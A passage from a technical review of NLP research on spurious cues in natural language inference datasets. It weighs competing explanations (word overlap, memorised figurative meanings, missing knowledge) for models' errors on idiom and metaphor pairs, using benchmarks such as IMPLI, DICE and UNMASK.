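Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the competency view treats very different correlations alike. If a group of reviewers likes pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "The pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the label. Using a small artificial language, Eisenstein shows that a feature can be informative even when the label is invariant to it, and uninformative even when the label depends on it.

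As an example of the first case, suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The name of the dish then predicts the label well, even though swapping the dish names would not change whether a review is positive. A model that learns this cue will fail on reviews by people with other tastes.

For the opposite case, suppose the reviews take four equally common forms:

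- "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive
- "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative

Every word now occurs equally often with both labels, so the data meet the competency standard. But changing the adjective, or adding or removing the negation, reverses the label.

Eisenstein concludes that the artifacts worth removing are features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. Counting how often features and labels occur together cannot identify these artifacts, because predicting the effect of a change requires knowledge of the task. Even the toy language meets the competency standard only if it is exactly balanced in several respects at once. A richer grammar would add more such conditions, so ordinary text will almost never meet the standard. This is a strong objection to competency as a description of language, but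 a weaker one to competency as a standard for building tests, which is how Gardner's group mainly uses it.

### What balancing a dataset cannot do

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that adding or removing examples until single words no longer correlate with labels leaves some spurious correlations in place. They also argue that balancing, if taken far enough, removes things a model ought to learn.

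Their example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model could learn what "not" does, or it could memorise the four phrases, in which case it would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem arises with longer combinations. If every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn.

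Serrano and colleagues observed part of this problem in real data. They reweighted training examples to weaken the correlations between thousands of single words and the labels, but some correlations between word pairs and labels became stronger.

The other objection concerns defaults, the meanings readers assume when they have no further context. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else will assume they are. Schwartz and Stanovsky consider such defaults central to understanding language, since texts leave most of their context unstated. NLI depends on them because it counts a very probable inference as entailment. "Kicked the bucket" normally means "died", and a model trained on data balanced between the figurative and literal uses would lose that sensible default. A default of this kind fails on the Swiss cheese pairs in IMPLI.

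These arguments are reasons not to remove every correlation, but they don't rule out removing known artifacts. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves say that balancing can improve generalisation, and it isn't useful for a model to assume by default that a sentence about a cat is false.

### Features that are needed but not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the most useful distinction in this dispute. They ask what would happen to the label if one removed or added a feature, and define two probabilities:

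- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if one added the feature.

A feature is spurious, in their terms, if its probability of sufficiency is low. A spurious feature whose probability of necessity is also low is irrelevant, and a model should ignore it. If the probability of necessity is high, even a perfect reader needs the feature but must combine it with others.

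Adding "and green is not red" to a hypothesis, or removing it, never changes the correct label, because the phrase is true whatever the premise says. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" with or without the phrase. The phrase is therefore irrelevant, and any change it causes in a model's prediction is a fault. Joshi's group used an even plainer irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis. In their modified MNLI data, 90% of the pairs with these marks were neutral.

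The word "not" can be necessary for a label without being enough to determine it. "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", but the contradiction disappears if "not" is removed, so no reader could label this pair without using the word. Yet "not" does not guarantee a contradiction, since "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight". A model should therefore use "not", and it goes wrong only if it ignores what the word negates. The word is also not necessary in every sentence. In "and green is not red", for example, it is irrelevant to the label.

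Joshi's group class high word overlap between premise and hypothesis as necessary but not sufficient for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but the hypothesis usually no longer follows if a random word replaces one of the shared words, as in "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor". To estimate the probability of necessity, they had a language model replace words and then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for the exclamation marks, but they are rough because they come from only 20 examples.

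How to classify overlap is debatable. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" reduces the overlap, but it also changes who paid the doctor, which is why the label changes. A rewording such as "The performer gave the physician money" reduces the overlap much more and is still entailed. Ravuru and Srivastava accordingly describe overlap as logically independent of the label. The disagreement is about which replacements to allow, since overlap is often necessary if random words can replace shared ones but never necessary if the meaning has to stay the same.

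A model trained on pairs with many shared words needs other skills for pairs with few. Joshi's group trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with labels balanced so that overlap did not predict them. The model did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, which more often require world knowledge. For the exclamation marks, training on one set of pairs and testing on the other made little difference to performance.

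It is also harder to test whether a model relies too much on a necessary feature. Removing "not" can change the correct answer, so a tester has to keep the feature and change the context instead. For overlap, the results depend heavily on how this is done. RoBERTa got 56% of the non-entailing pairs in HANS right, but 94% of the non-entailing MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. BERT got 13% and 83%. Joshi's group attribute the gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as passives. Part of the gap probably has a simpler cause, since many of the MNLI hypotheses contain a word that is not in the premise and the HANS hypotheses do not.

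### Testing whether a model uses a cue

Gardner's group tested whether a model fine-tuned on SNLI relies on individual words by giving it one word at a time and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. The high-*z* words raised the predicted probability of their label by 15 percentage points for entailment, 8 for neutral and 13 for contradiction. The words clearly affect the model's predictions, but one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in full sentences could be quite different.

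Serrano and colleagues used ordinary test pairs to check whether models rely on particular words. A model that relies on "nobody" should be more accurate when the word occurs with its usual label than when it occurs with another. Three fine-tuned RoBERTa models showed this gap across the words most strongly associated with one label in SNLI, and chance could not plausibly explain it (*p* ≤ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷). However, pairs with an unusual label may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap does not prove that the words caused the errors.

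Showing that a cue affects a prediction requires changing the cue while keeping everything relevant to the label the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls this an invariance test. A sensitivity test does the reverse, making a small change that alters the correct label. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises were a sensitivity test. RoBERTa got most of them right, whereas a bag-of-words model that also received both sentences got only 16% right. A model can do well on a sensitivity test and still give some weight to cues it should ignore.

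Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK is a largely automatic invariance test, which they applied to BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning both on MNLI. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as "more than two words occur in both sentences". This produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the program had repaired faulty code and merged duplicates.
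2. A statistical test keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the sample and again in a held-out part. The program ranks these and selects ten.
3. For each pattern, the program takes pairs that have it but whose correct label is not the one it predicts. It checks whether the model chooses the predicted label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer. If the label is right, the program measures how much the edit changed the fine-tuned model's probability for the label that the pattern predicts.

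Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as verified if removing it lowers this probability by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table gives the results, which were the same in three training runs of each model. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Cue | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change for BERT (points) | Verified for |
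|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words are shared | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
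| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
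| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

UNMASK verified nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Overlap had the largest effect, even though its odds ratios were only 3 to 3.5 and other cues had stronger correlations.

All ten cues passed step 3 for both models, including the four that the edits did not confirm for RoBERTa. Models can therefore make more errors on pairs with a cue even when there is no good evidence that the cue causes those errors, so comparisons like the one by Serrano and colleagues call for care.

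However, the counts of nine and six are less precise than they appear. The cue that failed the test for both models had only 27 edited pairs, and an effect of the observed size would have had about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance. The drop of 7.4 points is larger than two of the drops that counted as verified. Almost every pair with this cue also has opposite absolutes, which BERT does seem to use. The result for this cue is better described as undecided.

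The cues also overlap in other ways. Three are versions of lexical overlap, and most of the rest involve negation. Every pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis also counts as having a negation word there, so it is odd that RoBERTa relies on the broader cue but not the narrower one. GPT-4o often removed several cues at once, so all the measured effects, like those for overlap, are upper limits.

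### When language models write and check the edits

The test depends on the quality of the edits. If a rewrite weakens the contradiction between two sentences, even a model that ignores the cue should become less confident, and the program would wrongly count this as reliance on the cue. Qwen3-32B is supposed to catch such cases, but its labels matched the majority human label on only 80% of a set of unusually contentious NLI pairs.

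A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 had clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the label and the model followed every change, the average probability could fall by up to ten points even if the model did not use the cue. The drops for overlap, between 11 and 15 points, are too large for this explanation. Most of the drops for negation are small enough for label changes to explain them, but a fall of the full ten points is unlikely because the five borderline edits changed the meaning only slightly.

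Edits can also leave part of the cue in place, which makes the model's reliance on it look weaker than it is. In one example, the hypothesis is that no temple in Nepal can be built as a pagoda because "no one knows" how. In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is unknown. The code lists "can't" as a negation but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed.

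The original pairs also came from MNLI's training data, so the models had already seen them with their labels and might be less confident about any new wording.

Results on film reviews partly address these worries. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same procedure to remove opinion words such as "terrible" while keeping the overall verdict. BERT's predictions changed by less than one point on average, so rewriting a text does not always reduce a model's confidence. None of the 13 cues tested was verified, but this does not show that BERT ignores "terrible". The edited reviews still express the same opinion in other words, which BERT evidently recognises. Editing the overlap in NLI examples also preserves their meaning, but it changes the predictions.

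### From reliance to errors

A verified cue does not necessarily cause errors. UNMASK measures probabilities, and if the probability of "entailment" falls from 0.95 to 0.82, the predicted label is still "entailment". The edited pairs were also ones where the cue pointed to the correct label, so using it did no harm there. The cue can cause errors only on pairs where it points to the wrong label, and the number of errors depends on how common such pairs are and how strong the other evidence is.

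To attribute a particular error to lexical overlap, one would have to reword the hypothesis so that it keeps its meaning but shares fewer words with the premise, and see whether the error disappears. For example, a model might wrongly judge that "Now Paul will think twice" entails "Now Paul will score twice". The hypothesis could be reworded as "From here on, Paul is going to get two goals". If the model rejects the reworded version, the shared words probably caused the error. If it accepts that version too, the error must have another cause, such as the model not knowing what "think twice" means.

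## Competing explanations of the failures on idioms

RoBERTa's errors on IMPLI seem to show that the model does not understand idioms. Written out, the argument for this has four premises:

1. A reader who understands an idiom can tell which sentences follow from it and which do not.
2. The non-entailing idiom pairs in IMPLI test that ability.
3. RoBERTa labels most of the adversarial and hand-written pairs "entailment".
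4. Nothing but a lack of understanding explains these errors.

Premise 3 is safe, since wrong labels in the dataset could explain only a small part of the errors. Premise 1 is plausible for people but less so for a classifier, which may encode a meaning without using it to choose a label. BERT seems to have done this with subjects and objects until Min and colleagues added a few hundred sentences with the two swapped to its training data. Premise 2 holds for some pairs more than others. Rejecting "tailor" as the meaning of "man of the cloth" takes knowledge of the idiom, but a reader can see that "think twice" doesn't entail "score twice" without knowing what "think twice" means.

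Premise 4 is the weakest, because at least three more specific explanations are available:

- Overlap: the model answers "entailment" because the two sentences are nearly identical, whatever the idiom means.
- Stored meaning: the model has memorised what the idiom usually means and applies that meaning even where the words are literal.
- Missing knowledge: the model does not know the idiom, so it cannot tell a right definition from a wrong one.

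Missing knowledge is also a lack of understanding, but a limited one. It concerns particular idioms, and supplying the definition should cure it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about how often the model should answer "entailment" for each kind of pair. The last column gives the results for the larger RoBERTa.

| Pairs | Overlap | Stored meaning | Missing knowledge | Observed |
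|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, correct paraphrase | high | high | no higher than for wrong definitions | 87–89% |
| Idioms, definition in literal context | high | high | low | 46% |
| Idioms, adversarial definition | high | low | no lower than for correct ones | 58% |
| Idioms, antonym | high | low | no lower than for correct ones | 22% |
| Idioms, hand-written non-entailment | high | low, unless the hypothesis repeats the idiom | depends on the edit | 65% |
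| Metaphors, hand-written non-entailment | high | no prediction | no prediction | 16% |

The exception in the fifth row concerns pairs like "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" and "The girl kicked the bucket on the right". A model that always reads the idiom figuratively would interpret both sentences as reporting a death, so it might well accept the second as entailed by the first.

No single explanation matches the observed column. The model accepts 87% of correct definitions and 58% of adversarial ones, although a program inserted both into figurative sentences in the same way. The two figures should be much closer if only overlap mattered, or if the model knew none of the idioms. But a wrong definition often fits the rest of the sentence badly, so part of the 29-point difference may come from plausibility rather than knowledge of the idioms. Stored meanings alone don't explain the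 58%, because a model that had memorised "clergyman" for "man of the cloth" and used it should reject "tailor".

### Errors among the closest pairs

Stowe and colleagues favoured overlap as an explanation, based on the Levenshtein distance between premise and hypothesis. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "think twice" to "score twice" takes five substitutions, and changing "gun" to "mule" takes two substitutions and one insertion.

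They plotted the distribution of these distances for correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs in IMPLI and MNLI. The two sentences in most IMPLI pairs are much closer than those in MNLI pairs. Among the non-entailing IMPLI pairs, the errors are concentrated at the smallest distances, as one would expect if the model treated similarity as a sign of entailment.

The plots have two weaknesses as evidence. They combine all non-entailing pairs, 77% of which are adversarial definitions, so the pattern may not hold for the hand-written pairs. They also don't separate the effect of distance from that of how plausible a wrong definition seems. The closest adversarial pairs tend to have invented meanings that reuse words from the idiom, as when "as right as rain" becomes "as reliable as rain". A reader who didn't know the idiom would find these definitions hard to reject even if the rest of the sentence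 were completely reworded.

The results on metaphor pairs are harder to explain by overlap. In IMPLI's gold metaphor set, where sentences average nine words, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri measured an average distance between paired sentences of about 12 characters, roughly the length of two words. Yet RoBERTa correctly rejects 84% of the non-entailing pairs. The average distance also covers entailing pairs, and there is no matching figure for the hand-written idioms, so the idiom and metaphor pairs may still differ somewhat in how similar their sentences are.

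Ordinary NLI data provide another comparison. In the SNLI test by Rajaee and colleagues, the smaller RoBERTa rejected 93% of the non-entailing pairs with an overlap of at least 80% but less than 100%. "Now Paul will score twice" is in this range, and so are other hand-written hypotheses:

- "How have you calmed the storm?" shares 83% of its words with "How have you weathered the storm?"
- "They went to party somewhere in the area" shares 88% with "They went to ground somewhere in the area".

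The smaller RoBERTa classified only 31% of all the hand-written idiom pairs correctly. Photo captions might be easier, but Joshi and colleagues' result on MNLI was similar to the result on captions. High but incomplete overlap does not usually make this model predict "entailment", so something about the idiom pairs must prevent it from detecting the changed words or giving them enough weight.

### What a changed word has to signal

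In the SNLI pairs that models get right, the new word often excludes the one it replaces. "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" does not entail the same sentence about two women, and comparing "men" with "women" is enough to see this. Many of the metaphor pairs work similarly, as when "mule" replaces "gun".

An idiom often has no such word to compare. In "After taking a bow, the cast met Margaret backstage", the adversarial version replaces "taking a bow" with "apologizing". No single word in the premise conflicts with "apologizing", so the model has to compare it with the meaning of the whole phrase. Comparing word by word can even mislead the model. "Right" and "reliable" are both favourable words that can describe the same person, and only somebody who knows the idiom will see that "reliable" doesn't capture its meaning. Stowe and colleagues noted that the two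 sentences in an adversarial pair are often similar in meaning as well as in wording.

Antonyms give a stronger signal, but a model has to learn to use it. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested four pre-BERT models on pairs that differed by an antonym. Every pair was a contradiction, so the possible wrong answers were "entailment" and "neutral". On average, "entailment" made up 86% of the errors for the matched MNLI genres and 88% for the mismatched ones. For two of the models it was over 99%. These older models evidently answered "entailment" because of the shared words, despite the antonym, whereas RoBERTa gets 78% of IMPLI's antonym pairs right.

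The 78% score on antonyms is weaker evidence against the overlap explanation than it looks, because the antonym hypotheses no longer contain the idiom and can differ a lot from their premises. For example, "I'll become healthy" shares only one of its three words with "I'll catch a cold". Overlap could still explain some of the difference between that score and the 35% for hand-written pairs. Comparing antonyms with adversarial definitions is fairer, because both replace the idiom with a new phrase. The model scores 78% on antonyms and 42% on adversarial definitions.

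High overlap can also make a difference easier to detect. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had a language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, which raised the average edit distance in the IMPLI pairs from 12 to 35. The accuracy of a prompted model, Qwen2.5 72B, then fell from 95% to 88%. It had correctly rejected the inference from "And they felt it rising, rising" to "And they felt the carpet rising, rising", but accepted it when the premise became "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height". "The carpet" had been the only difference between the two sentences, and the rewrite added many others.

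Some rewritten sentences changed the correct answer or introduced new metaphors, so less overlap is not the only reason for the drop. Qwen also had not been fine-tuned on MNLI. Still, the result suggests that overlap does not always make a pair harder.

A modified overlap explanation fits these results better than the simple one. The model tends to predict "entailment" when most words match, unless the remaining words conflict. With many idioms, it finds no conflict because it does not use the phrase's meaning. This explanation doesn't obviously cover "score twice", where the new word is an ordinary verb that adds information. MNLI contains many neutral pairs with added information, and RoBERTa usually doesn't label them "entailment".

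### Flexible and fixed idioms

The evidence for stored meanings comes from an analysis that Stowe's group designed for another purpose. It builds on a distinction that the linguists Nunberg, Sag and Wasow drew in 1994 between idioms whose parts each carry some of the meaning and idioms whose parts do not. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "the beans" to the secret, so speakers can rearrange the phrase, as in "the beans that were spilled by Martha". In "kick the bucket", neither part means anything like dying, and "the bucket that was kicked by John" refers only to a literal bucket.

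The researchers measured an idiom's flexibility as the percentage of its appearances in the test data that differ from its dictionary form. An idiom that appears ten times, three of them in a changed form, would score 30%. They then ranked the idioms by this score and by the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy on them, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

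They expected the model to do better on fixed idioms, which are easier to memorise. For the entailing pairs, they found no correlation between flexibility and accuracy (*r* = 0.004, *p* = 0.921). For literal contexts, accuracy was weakly correlated with flexibility (*r* = 0.188, *p* = 0.016), the opposite of what they expected. They suggested that the model memorises a figurative meaning for each fixed idiom and applies it even when the words are meant literally. It would learn a less definite meaning for flexible idioms, and so rely more on context.

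The relationship was not significant for adversarial definitions either. The paper reports *r* = 0.45 and *p* = 0.399, but these values are consistent only if the test covered about five idioms, so 0.45 is probably a misprint for 0.045.

This pattern fits the stored-meaning explanation. A memorised meaning should cause errors in literal contexts but not when somebody offers a wrong definition of a figurative phrase. But the evidence is weak for several reasons:

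- A correlation of 0.188 means that flexibility accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy ranks.
- The *p*-value implies roughly 160 idioms, so each idiom's accuracy rests on five or six literal pairs on average.
- The researchers ran three tests. With the usual correction for this, the threshold is 0.0167, which the result barely meets.
- They proposed the explanation after seeing a result that contradicted their hypothesis.

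There is also a problem with the data. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) points out that most literal uses in MAGPIE, the main source of IMPLI's idioms, change the form of the phrase. In its example, "He kicked the tin bucket angrily", the inserted word reveals the literal meaning. Idioms with many literal uses of this kind get a high flexibility score, so the altered form may be what helps the model. That would still suggest that the usual form triggers a memorised meaning, but it would not show how the model represents flexible idioms.

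Labelling mistakes alone could even produce the correlation. The figurative uses that crowd workers marked as literal are probably more often in the idiom's usual form than in an altered one, so these mistakes would lower measured accuracy mostly for fixed idioms.

### Figurative and literal readings inside a model

Another way to look for stored meanings is to examine a model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through layers, each of which updates the vector for every word. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other words, and a second component, the MLP, transforms each word's vector separately. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) traces how these parts handle 245 idioms that also make sense literally. Most experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, and three other Llama and Qwen models gave similar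 results.

The model had to continue sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuations such as "old" or "sick" suggest a figurative reading, while "angry" suggests a literal one. The researchers selected 20 words typical of each reading and added up the probabilities the model gave them. Then they interfered with the model in two ways.

To knock out a component, they replaced its output at the idiom's words with its average output over all the sentences, which removes whatever the component contributed for that particular idiom. Knocking out attention in the second layer lowered the probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. Knockouts in the other early layers had similar effects, but knockouts after the first four or five layers had almost none. The early layers therefore seem to retrieve the figurative meaning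 and suppress the literal one.

Activation patching copies a component's output from one sentence into the model's processing of another. Patching the outputs of the early components that had mattered most for an idiom into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so", made the figurative continuations more likely, by 0.17 on average, and the literal ones less likely, by 0.29. Patching randomly chosen components changed either likelihood by less than 0.01.

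The literal reading persists, however. Further patching showed that the figurative reading mostly reaches the prediction through the vector of the next word, "because". A more direct route from the idiom to the prediction carries mainly the literal reading.

Oh and colleagues also put a sentence before the idiom to settle its meaning, such as "The vending machine ate his coins" for the literal meaning. Even after a literal context, knocking out the earliest layers reduced the probability of figurative continuations by about 0.33, so the model had still retrieved the figurative meaning to some extent. Attention in the fourth to eighth layers then shifted the model towards the literal meaning.

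These results support a moderate version of the stored-meaning explanation, in which the figurative meaning comes first and the context has to correct it, and count against the stronger version, in which the context makes no difference. They can't show how often the correction fails, because the researchers kept only examples where the context had already moved the model's predictions in the right direction.

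The results may also not apply to RoBERTa. Llama and Qwen are generative models, which process text from left to right and predict the next word, whereas RoBERTa processes each word using the words on both sides of it. Llama and Qwen also had not been fine-tuned to classify NLI pairs. Even if RoBERTa resolves an idiom in a similar way, the result might not affect the label its output layer produces. Oh's group also acknowledge that the method is limited because removing or replacing activations can put a model into states that never occur in normal use.

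Limited evidence about RoBERTa itself comes from *IdiomX*, in which Sharara and Abi Akl (2026) fine-tuned it to decide whether an expression is idiomatic or literal. It reached 92.6% accuracy, though some of its errors suggest that it defaults to a figurative reading. For example, it labelled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" idiomatic. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 86.5% on the same data, much of which a language model had written, so the task may not require much understanding of context. Still, RoBERTa's accuracy makes it less likely that the model can't tell the two uses apart. Fine-tuning on MNLI may just provide little training signal for the distinction.

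### Tests that change only the context

DICE, the dataset from Mi and colleagues, removes the clues that an altered form provides. It contains 2,066 sentences, half figurative and half literal, with 402 expressions that each have the same form in both. For example, "against the grain" is literal in carpenters' advice about sanding and figurative when a person gives in reluctantly. The figurative sentences come from existing datasets. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and linguistics experts rejected those in which the figurative meaning was still possible.

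The researchers asked 13 language models whether each use was literal or figurative. For some of these models, the table shows the share of expressions for which the model got every sentence of a given kind right, averaged over three wordings of the question.

| Model | All figurative sentences right | All literal sentences right | Every sentence right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 93% | 25% | 22% |
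| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 71% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 80% | 60% |

Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B clearly favour the figurative reading, as the stored-meaning explanation predicts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B do not, so learning idioms from text does not inevitably produce this preference.

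Mi and colleagues took the low figures in the last column as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics instead of the context, but those figures alone don't show this. Llama 3.1 405B labelled 88% of the sentences correctly, and each expression has about five sentences. If the model's errors were scattered at random, it would get every sentence right for roughly 53% of the expressions. The actual figure was 60%.

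The effect of frequency is also hard to explain by simple memorisation. As an expression became more frequent, models tended to get better at recognising its literal uses and worse at recognising its figurative ones. Memorisation would predict more errors on literal uses of common idioms, because their figurative meanings should be the most firmly stored. Perhaps models have seen common phrases used in both ways more often.

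A similar preference for figurative readings appears in other languages. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* covers 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Nine models chose each idiom's meaning in a sentence or dialogue from four options. They averaged 62% on figurative uses and 45% on literal ones. To measure a model's default reading, the researchers also asked what each idiom means without any context, offering only the correct figurative and literal meanings.

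| Model | Chose figurative meaning without context | Accuracy, figurative use | Accuracy, literal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 96% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 85% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 91% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 76% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 49% | 51% | 64% |

The paper concludes that a strong figurative default makes models worse at recognising literal uses. Mixtral fits this conclusion well, since it has hardly any figurative default and scores best on literal uses. Across all nine models, however, the figurative default correlates slightly positively (about 0.2) with accuracy on literal uses. The weakest models do badly on everything. This may hide a real effect, but the comparison between models does not establish one.

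Not knowing the idiom is a real obstacle for some models. In the same study, models averaged 58.5% when asked for an idiom's figurative meaning without any context, and 74% when given the context and the English meaning. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 51% to 78%. But missing knowledge can't explain the errors on literal uses, since Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled 95% of the figurative meanings and still got only about half of the literal uses right.

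Part of the gap may come from the test. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, and some literal options match the sentences less well. People also found literal uses somewhat harder, scoring 89% on them and 97% on figurative uses in a sample from nine of the languages, but this difference is much smaller than Gemini's.

### Which explanation fits which pairs

The best explanation for the errors on adversarial definitions is that the model lacks or fails to use knowledge of the idiom, and also tends to predict "entailment" when most words match. A stored meaning would help the model reject these definitions, so it cannot cause the errors. The model evidently has some knowledge of the idioms, because it accepts correct definitions much more often.

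The hand-written pairs probably involve the same combination. Zeng and colleagues' BART model did much better on these pairs after extra training on the meanings of idioms, which is some evidence for this. Better knowledge of the idioms is the natural explanation, though such training can change a model in other ways too. Adding idiom pairs to MNLI helped RoBERTa much less. Pairs such as "score twice" need a different explanation, and it isn't clear that the model gets them wrong, since its answers to individual pairs aren't available.

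A memorised figurative meaning is the leading explanation only for failures on pairs that replace a literally used idiom with its figurative definition. A model that didn't know the idiom should find these pairs easy, and other models tend towards figurative readings, which makes this kind of error plausible. But RoBERTa labels 54% of the pairs as non-entailing, so it can't be applying a memorised meaning every time, and these pairs have the least reliable labels in IMPLI.

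The conflicts within the antonym and metaphor pairs best explain the high scores on them. Overlap seems to matter throughout, but mainly as a default that other evidence can override.

RoBERTa's errors therefore do not show that it lacks all understanding of idioms, because some come from pairs that were hard for other reasons. They do undermine the claim that its score of 87% to 89% on correct paraphrases shows understanding, since it also accepts most of the adversarial definitions.

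### An experiment that would separate them

IMPLI cannot settle the matter because its kinds of pair differ in several ways at once. A better test would use the same idiom in the same form, keep the overlap constant and change only the context. For "kick the bucket", the two premises could be:

- "Grandpa suffered another heart attack, and in hospital he kicked the bucket."
- "Grandpa tripped over the bucket, and in anger he kicked the bucket."

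Each hypothesis would repeat its premise but replace "kicked the bucket" with three words that the premise does not contain. Every hypothesis then shares nine of its twelve words with its premise. The explanations predict the following answers:

| Context | Hypothesis ends | Correct label | Overlap | Stored meaning | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | "he lost his life" | entailment | entailment | entailment | non-entailment |
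| Heart attack | "he struck a pail" | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment | entailment |
| Tripped | "he lost his life" | non-entailment | entailment | entailment | non-entailment |
| Tripped | "he struck a pail" | entailment | entailment | non-entailment | entailment |
| Either | "he bought a car" | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |

For the last column, we assume that a model that has not learned the idiom interprets it literally. Only a model that uses both the idiom's meaning and the context should get all the labels right.

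The test would need some controls. A heart attack already makes death likely, so the model might label "he lost his life" as entailed without using the idiom. Replacing "kicked the bucket" in the premise with something neutral, such as "read the paper", would show whether it does. Rewording the shared part of the hypothesis would show how much the overlap contributes. The researchers should also test beforehand which idioms the model can match with their definitions, since missing knowledge should cause errors only on the idioms it can't match.

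DICE has 402 expressions, each used in the same form in both literal and figurative sentences, and these sentences could serve as premises. Researchers would still need to write matched hypotheses and have several people label them, ideally without telling them which label the writer intended.

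## How far benchmark scores are inflated

Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that a model gets from spurious cues and would lose if those cues were absent or reversed. The larger RoBERTa gets about 90% of MNLI right but only 35% of the hand-written non-entailing idiom pairs, so some of its MNLI score may come from such cues instead of inference. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* reports a similar problem outside NLI in its 2026 review of fact-checking datasets. On FEVER, models given only the claim are competitive with models that are also given the evidence.

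### Absent cues and misleading cues

Inflation is the difference between a model's benchmark score and its score on a second test, so its size depends on which second test is used. Suppose a model works out the label from the two sentences for 70% of the benchmark's pairs and follows a cue for the other 30%. If the cue is right for 80% of those, the model scores 70 + 24 = 94% on the benchmark.

- On a test without cues, the model has to guess for the 30%. With three labels it gets a third of them right and scores 80%, so the inflation is 14 points.
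- On a test where the cues always mislead, it gets none of the 30% right and scores 70%, so the inflation is 24 points.

Both answers are correct, but only the 80% estimates how the model would do on text where the cues carry no information.

Tests without cues are hard to build and hard to compare with the original benchmark. On the English version of SEA-NLI, a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, Chomphooyod and colleagues measured an F1 score (a measure related to accuracy) of 87 for the prompted model Gemma 3 27B, and 21 when it was given only the hypotheses. The difference between that 87 and a score on MNLI would not measure how much cues inflate the MNLI score, because the two datasets also differ in subject matter and difficulty. Comparing pairs from the same benchmark is fairer.

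### Easy and hard pairs

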